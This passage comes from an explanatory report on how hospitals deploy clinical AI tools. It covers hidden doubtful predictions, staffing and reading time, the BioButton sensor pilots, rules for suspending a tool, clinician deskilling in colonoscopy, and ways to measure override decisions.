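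| | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatment, where none was required | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, where it was required | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the doubtful predictions prevented the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians missed about as many treatments whether these predictions were shown or withheld, and more than they did without AI. If 100 decisions call for treatment and 100 do not, and a missed treatment does twice as much harm as a needless one, the weighted harm is 102 without AI, 125 with the doubtful predictions withheld and 137 with them shown.

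Clinicians may have assumed that a patient did not have a condition when the software showed no prediction for it, or they may have concentrated on the conditions with visible predictions. They had all ticked a box confirming that the software might have predicted the condition without showing the prediction, so such a warning is evidently not enough. Missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 among the rest. Experience may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups.

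A hospital would probably do worse than this, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Real software would have to use something like its own confidence scores, so it would still show errors that scored highly. One alternative is to hide every prediction for a patient when any of them is doubtful. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation study in which hiding the whole output reduced the harm from wrong AI, but they did not test this in their own experiment.

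### Protecting the time to check

If the hypothetical radiologist were given protected time for the 70 extra minutes needed to check 20 doubtful outputs, reading the same 80 scans would take 550 minutes instead of 480. The department would need about 15% more radiologist hours, or patients would wait longer.

Support for protected reading time and volume limits is inferred from other evidence rather than from trials of the limits themselves. The closest to such a trial is the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which a ten-second countdown made errors larger but not more frequent. To test the limits directly, researchers would need to randomly assign departments to different daily limits and have experts check a sample of their reports. They would also need to measure the harm to patients who waited longer under the lower limits.

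Hospitals can limit alerts as well as scans. Modi cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. A hospital that improves its sepsis model could therefore send fewer alerts, though it would then find fewer additional patients than if it had kept the number of alerts the same.

Staffing plans are easier to defend if they leave out time savings from AI until someone has measured them, because forecasts have often been too high. Studies of software that listens to consultations and writes the notes have found savings from almost nothing to 22 minutes a day, according to Scientific American. At Mount Sinai in New York, the head of a heart-procedure unit said that an AI agent that telephones patients had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or roughly nine hours a week. A nurse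 at the hospital told the city council that nurses still had to check the agent's work, so the true saving is smaller if the 200 hours do not allow for that checking.

A department could keep its old staffing for three to six months, measure how long the whole job takes with the software, and only then decide what to do with any time saved. Modi suggests using some of it for staffing and training. The hospital would have to pay for the software and the full staff at once, and it may find that the software saves no time.

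### The BioButton pilot

In November 2023, UC Davis Health in California began using the BioButton, the chest sensor that Beebe described, to monitor patients with blood cancers and bone marrow transplants. The manufacturer, BioIntelliSense (2023), called the programme "transformational". Before the launch, Beebe, who is also a union representative, had used a clause in the nurses' contract to request a formal discussion with hospital leaders.

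Nurses asked how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to alerts. Beebe said the leaders had few clear answers. They told the nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain, a particular danger for these patients. Beebe objected that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, none of which the device measured. By the time heart rate, temperature or breathing changed, she said, the patient could be close to death.

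The hospital ran the device alongside its existing monitors for about a year, then dropped it. This was a sensible test because the old monitors protected patients if the new device failed, and the hospital could check whether nurses learned anything new from the alerts. A trial that counted only correct alerts could have made the device look useful even if nurses already knew about the problems it detected.

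Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group, kept the BioButton. KFF Health News described a control centre there where about 15 nurses and technicians monitored hundreds of patients' readings. Hospital officials said they had not changed nurse staffing because of the device and did not plan to. Staff in a control centre can screen out some false alerts before they interrupt a bedside nurse, which may be one reason the two hospitals reached different decisions. But a control centre costs money, and its staff cannot see whether a patient is slurring their words.

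Under the contract clause, the nurses could discuss the device but not block it, and the hospital went ahead with the pilot. The hospital then rejected the device, but it is unclear whether the nurses' objections led to that decision, because the hospital said only that the alerts offered no clear advantage. The clause did make leaders hear before the launch why the device might not detect a stroke in time. Other contracts protect nurses' clinical judgment directly. Both kinds of clause cover only the staff in the contract, and a right to discuss each tool can delay good tools as well as bad ones.

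### Testing a tool and switching it off

Hospitals cannot assume that a product cleared by regulators has been shown to help patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed unregistered studies, and a tool that measures the heart on a scan may not need a trial with deaths as an outcome. Even so, most hospitals that want to know how a product affects their patients will have to test it themselves.

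Many AI deployments seem better prepared on paperwork than on testing. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist for the British health service that its developers applied retrospectively to two AI deployments. At launch, data protection and purchasing were relatively complete, but local testing, staff readiness and rules for stopping the tool were less so. Staff also lacked a clear way to report disagreements with the software. The sample is small, and the developers did not check whether different assessors would give similar scores.

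Less is known about safeguards after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the software once it was in use, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. Yesil does not identify the review, and some of the hospitals may have had oversight that the studies left out, so this evidence does not establish the title's claim that deployment ends clinician oversight.

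A hospital needs a measurable threshold for suspending an AI tool and someone on every shift who can suspend it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers still need to establish which measurements should trigger action. For example, if 20% of a hospital's sepsis alerts are normally correct, staff could check 50 alerts each month and suspend the tool if five or fewer are correct. Even if the tool's accuracy hadn't changed, this rule would suspend it in about one month in 20. If the true share of correct alerts fell to 10%, the rule would catch the decline in about 62% of months, so detection would probably take a month or two. Checking more alerts would make the rule more reliable but take more staff time. The hospital must also decide how staff will screen patients while the tool is suspended.

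Nurses should help set these rules because they see many of the false alerts. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that he first staffed his team with doctors and added no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first and believing them when they disagree with doctors. That goes too far as a general rule, since a physician may know better whether a treatment is right, but a committee without nurses would miss how an alert affects the rest of a shift. At Mount Sinai, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool that predicts bedsores and trained colleagues to use it. Many nurses adopted it, though that does not show that its predictions are right.

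### Keeping the skill to disagree

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that relying too much on AI would erode their skills. The best measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths in the bowel as the doctor looks for them.

Polish researchers studied experienced doctors who had AI software on some days and not on others. In the three months before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% for colonoscopies they performed without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this drop as a signal that needs confirmation, because comparing two periods cannot rule out other changes, such as a different mix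 of patients.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
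|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was larger than chance would easily explain. They did not clearly keep that improvement without the software, so they appeared to have neither gained nor lost skill. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A three-year Japanese study likewise found no loss.

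Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian research, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to skill loss. The usual suggestion is regular practice without AI, but the Polish doctors already had days without it and found fewer adenomas on those days. Doctors may therefore also need feedback on what they missed. Days without AI also deprive patients of any benefit from the software. Radiologists can avoid this problem by practising on old scans with known diagnoses, but similar practice is harder to arrange for a live procedure or a bedside examination.

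AI may teach trainees as well as replace their practice. In two field experiments on lung cancer diagnosis, medical novices who had AI input during both training and earlier practice later diagnosed cases more accurately without it. The AI input also changed how much their errors differed from one another, which affects the value of a second opinion because colleagues who have learned to make the same mistakes will not catch each other's.

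Not every skill is worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would be unable to open the abdomen when complications arose (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). He said surgeons were eventually able to treat many of those complications without opening it. The same could happen with some diagnostic skills. Until it does, a hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the software's errors has to preserve the skills this requires.

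Planted errors test those skills directly. A department could add old scans with deliberately wrong AI outputs to the worklist and reveal each one as soon as the radiologist signs the report, so it never enters a patient's record. Researchers have used planted errors to measure whether people notice mistakes, but this does not show that planting them regularly keeps clinicians alert. The practice also takes reading time away from real patients and could make staff distrust good software.

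The results are better for assessing departments than individuals. If a radiologist catches 14 of 20 planted errors in a year, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If 20 radiologists together catch 280 of 400, the department's rate is probably between 65% and 75%.

### What to measure instead of the override rate

A maximum override rate, like a high target for agreement, can force clinicians to accept wrong outputs. A minimum, which a hospital might set to prevent automation bias, can force them to reject correct ones. Suppose software gives 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A clinician who made no mistakes would override 5%, so a minimum of 8% would force them to reject 30 correct outputs. Even a target of exactly 5% would reveal little about a clinician's judgment, because the 50 overrides could include all, some or none of the wrong outputs.

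| | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Mistaken decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinician B | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Clinician C | 0 | 50 | 100 |

A hospital has to check whether clinicians were right in a sample of decisions that includes both acceptances and overrides of the AI's output. Suppose clinicians accept 900 outputs and override 100, and experts review 50 of each. They find two mistaken acceptances and 20 mistaken overrides. Mistakes are ten times as common among the overrides, but there are nine times as many acceptances, so the full 1,000 decisions would include about 36 mistaken acceptances and 40 mistaken overrides. A hospital that reviewed only overrides would miss nearly half of the mistakes.

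Reviewers also need to weigh the harm, as in the lung-clot example. In the German programme, radiologists asked a conference of colleagues to review 8,032 scans that the software had labelled normal. Only 20 of these referrals, about one in 400, led to a cancer diagnosis. Whether the referrals were worthwhile depends on how much those 20 women gained from an earlier diagnosis and on the burden of the other referrals, including 1,905 recalls for further tests.

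Clinicians will record their reasons for overriding the AI honestly only if the review cannot easily be used against them. Modi warns that when hospitals track overrides, staff may rely on AI to protect themselves. Legal protection from retaliation would help, and the hospital can also keep the review separate from discipline by removing names and reporting results by department. The hospital would still need another process for serious cases, such as a physician who dismisses every alert without seeing the patient.

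Two reviewers who each spent ten minutes on 100 cases would need about 33 hours between them each month. A small hospital might manage only a quarter of that and have to combine several months of reviews before drawing conclusions. It could also measure how long clinicians take to decline an output and whether they decline less often for similar patients when the department is busy. Both measurements would take less staff time than reviewing cases.
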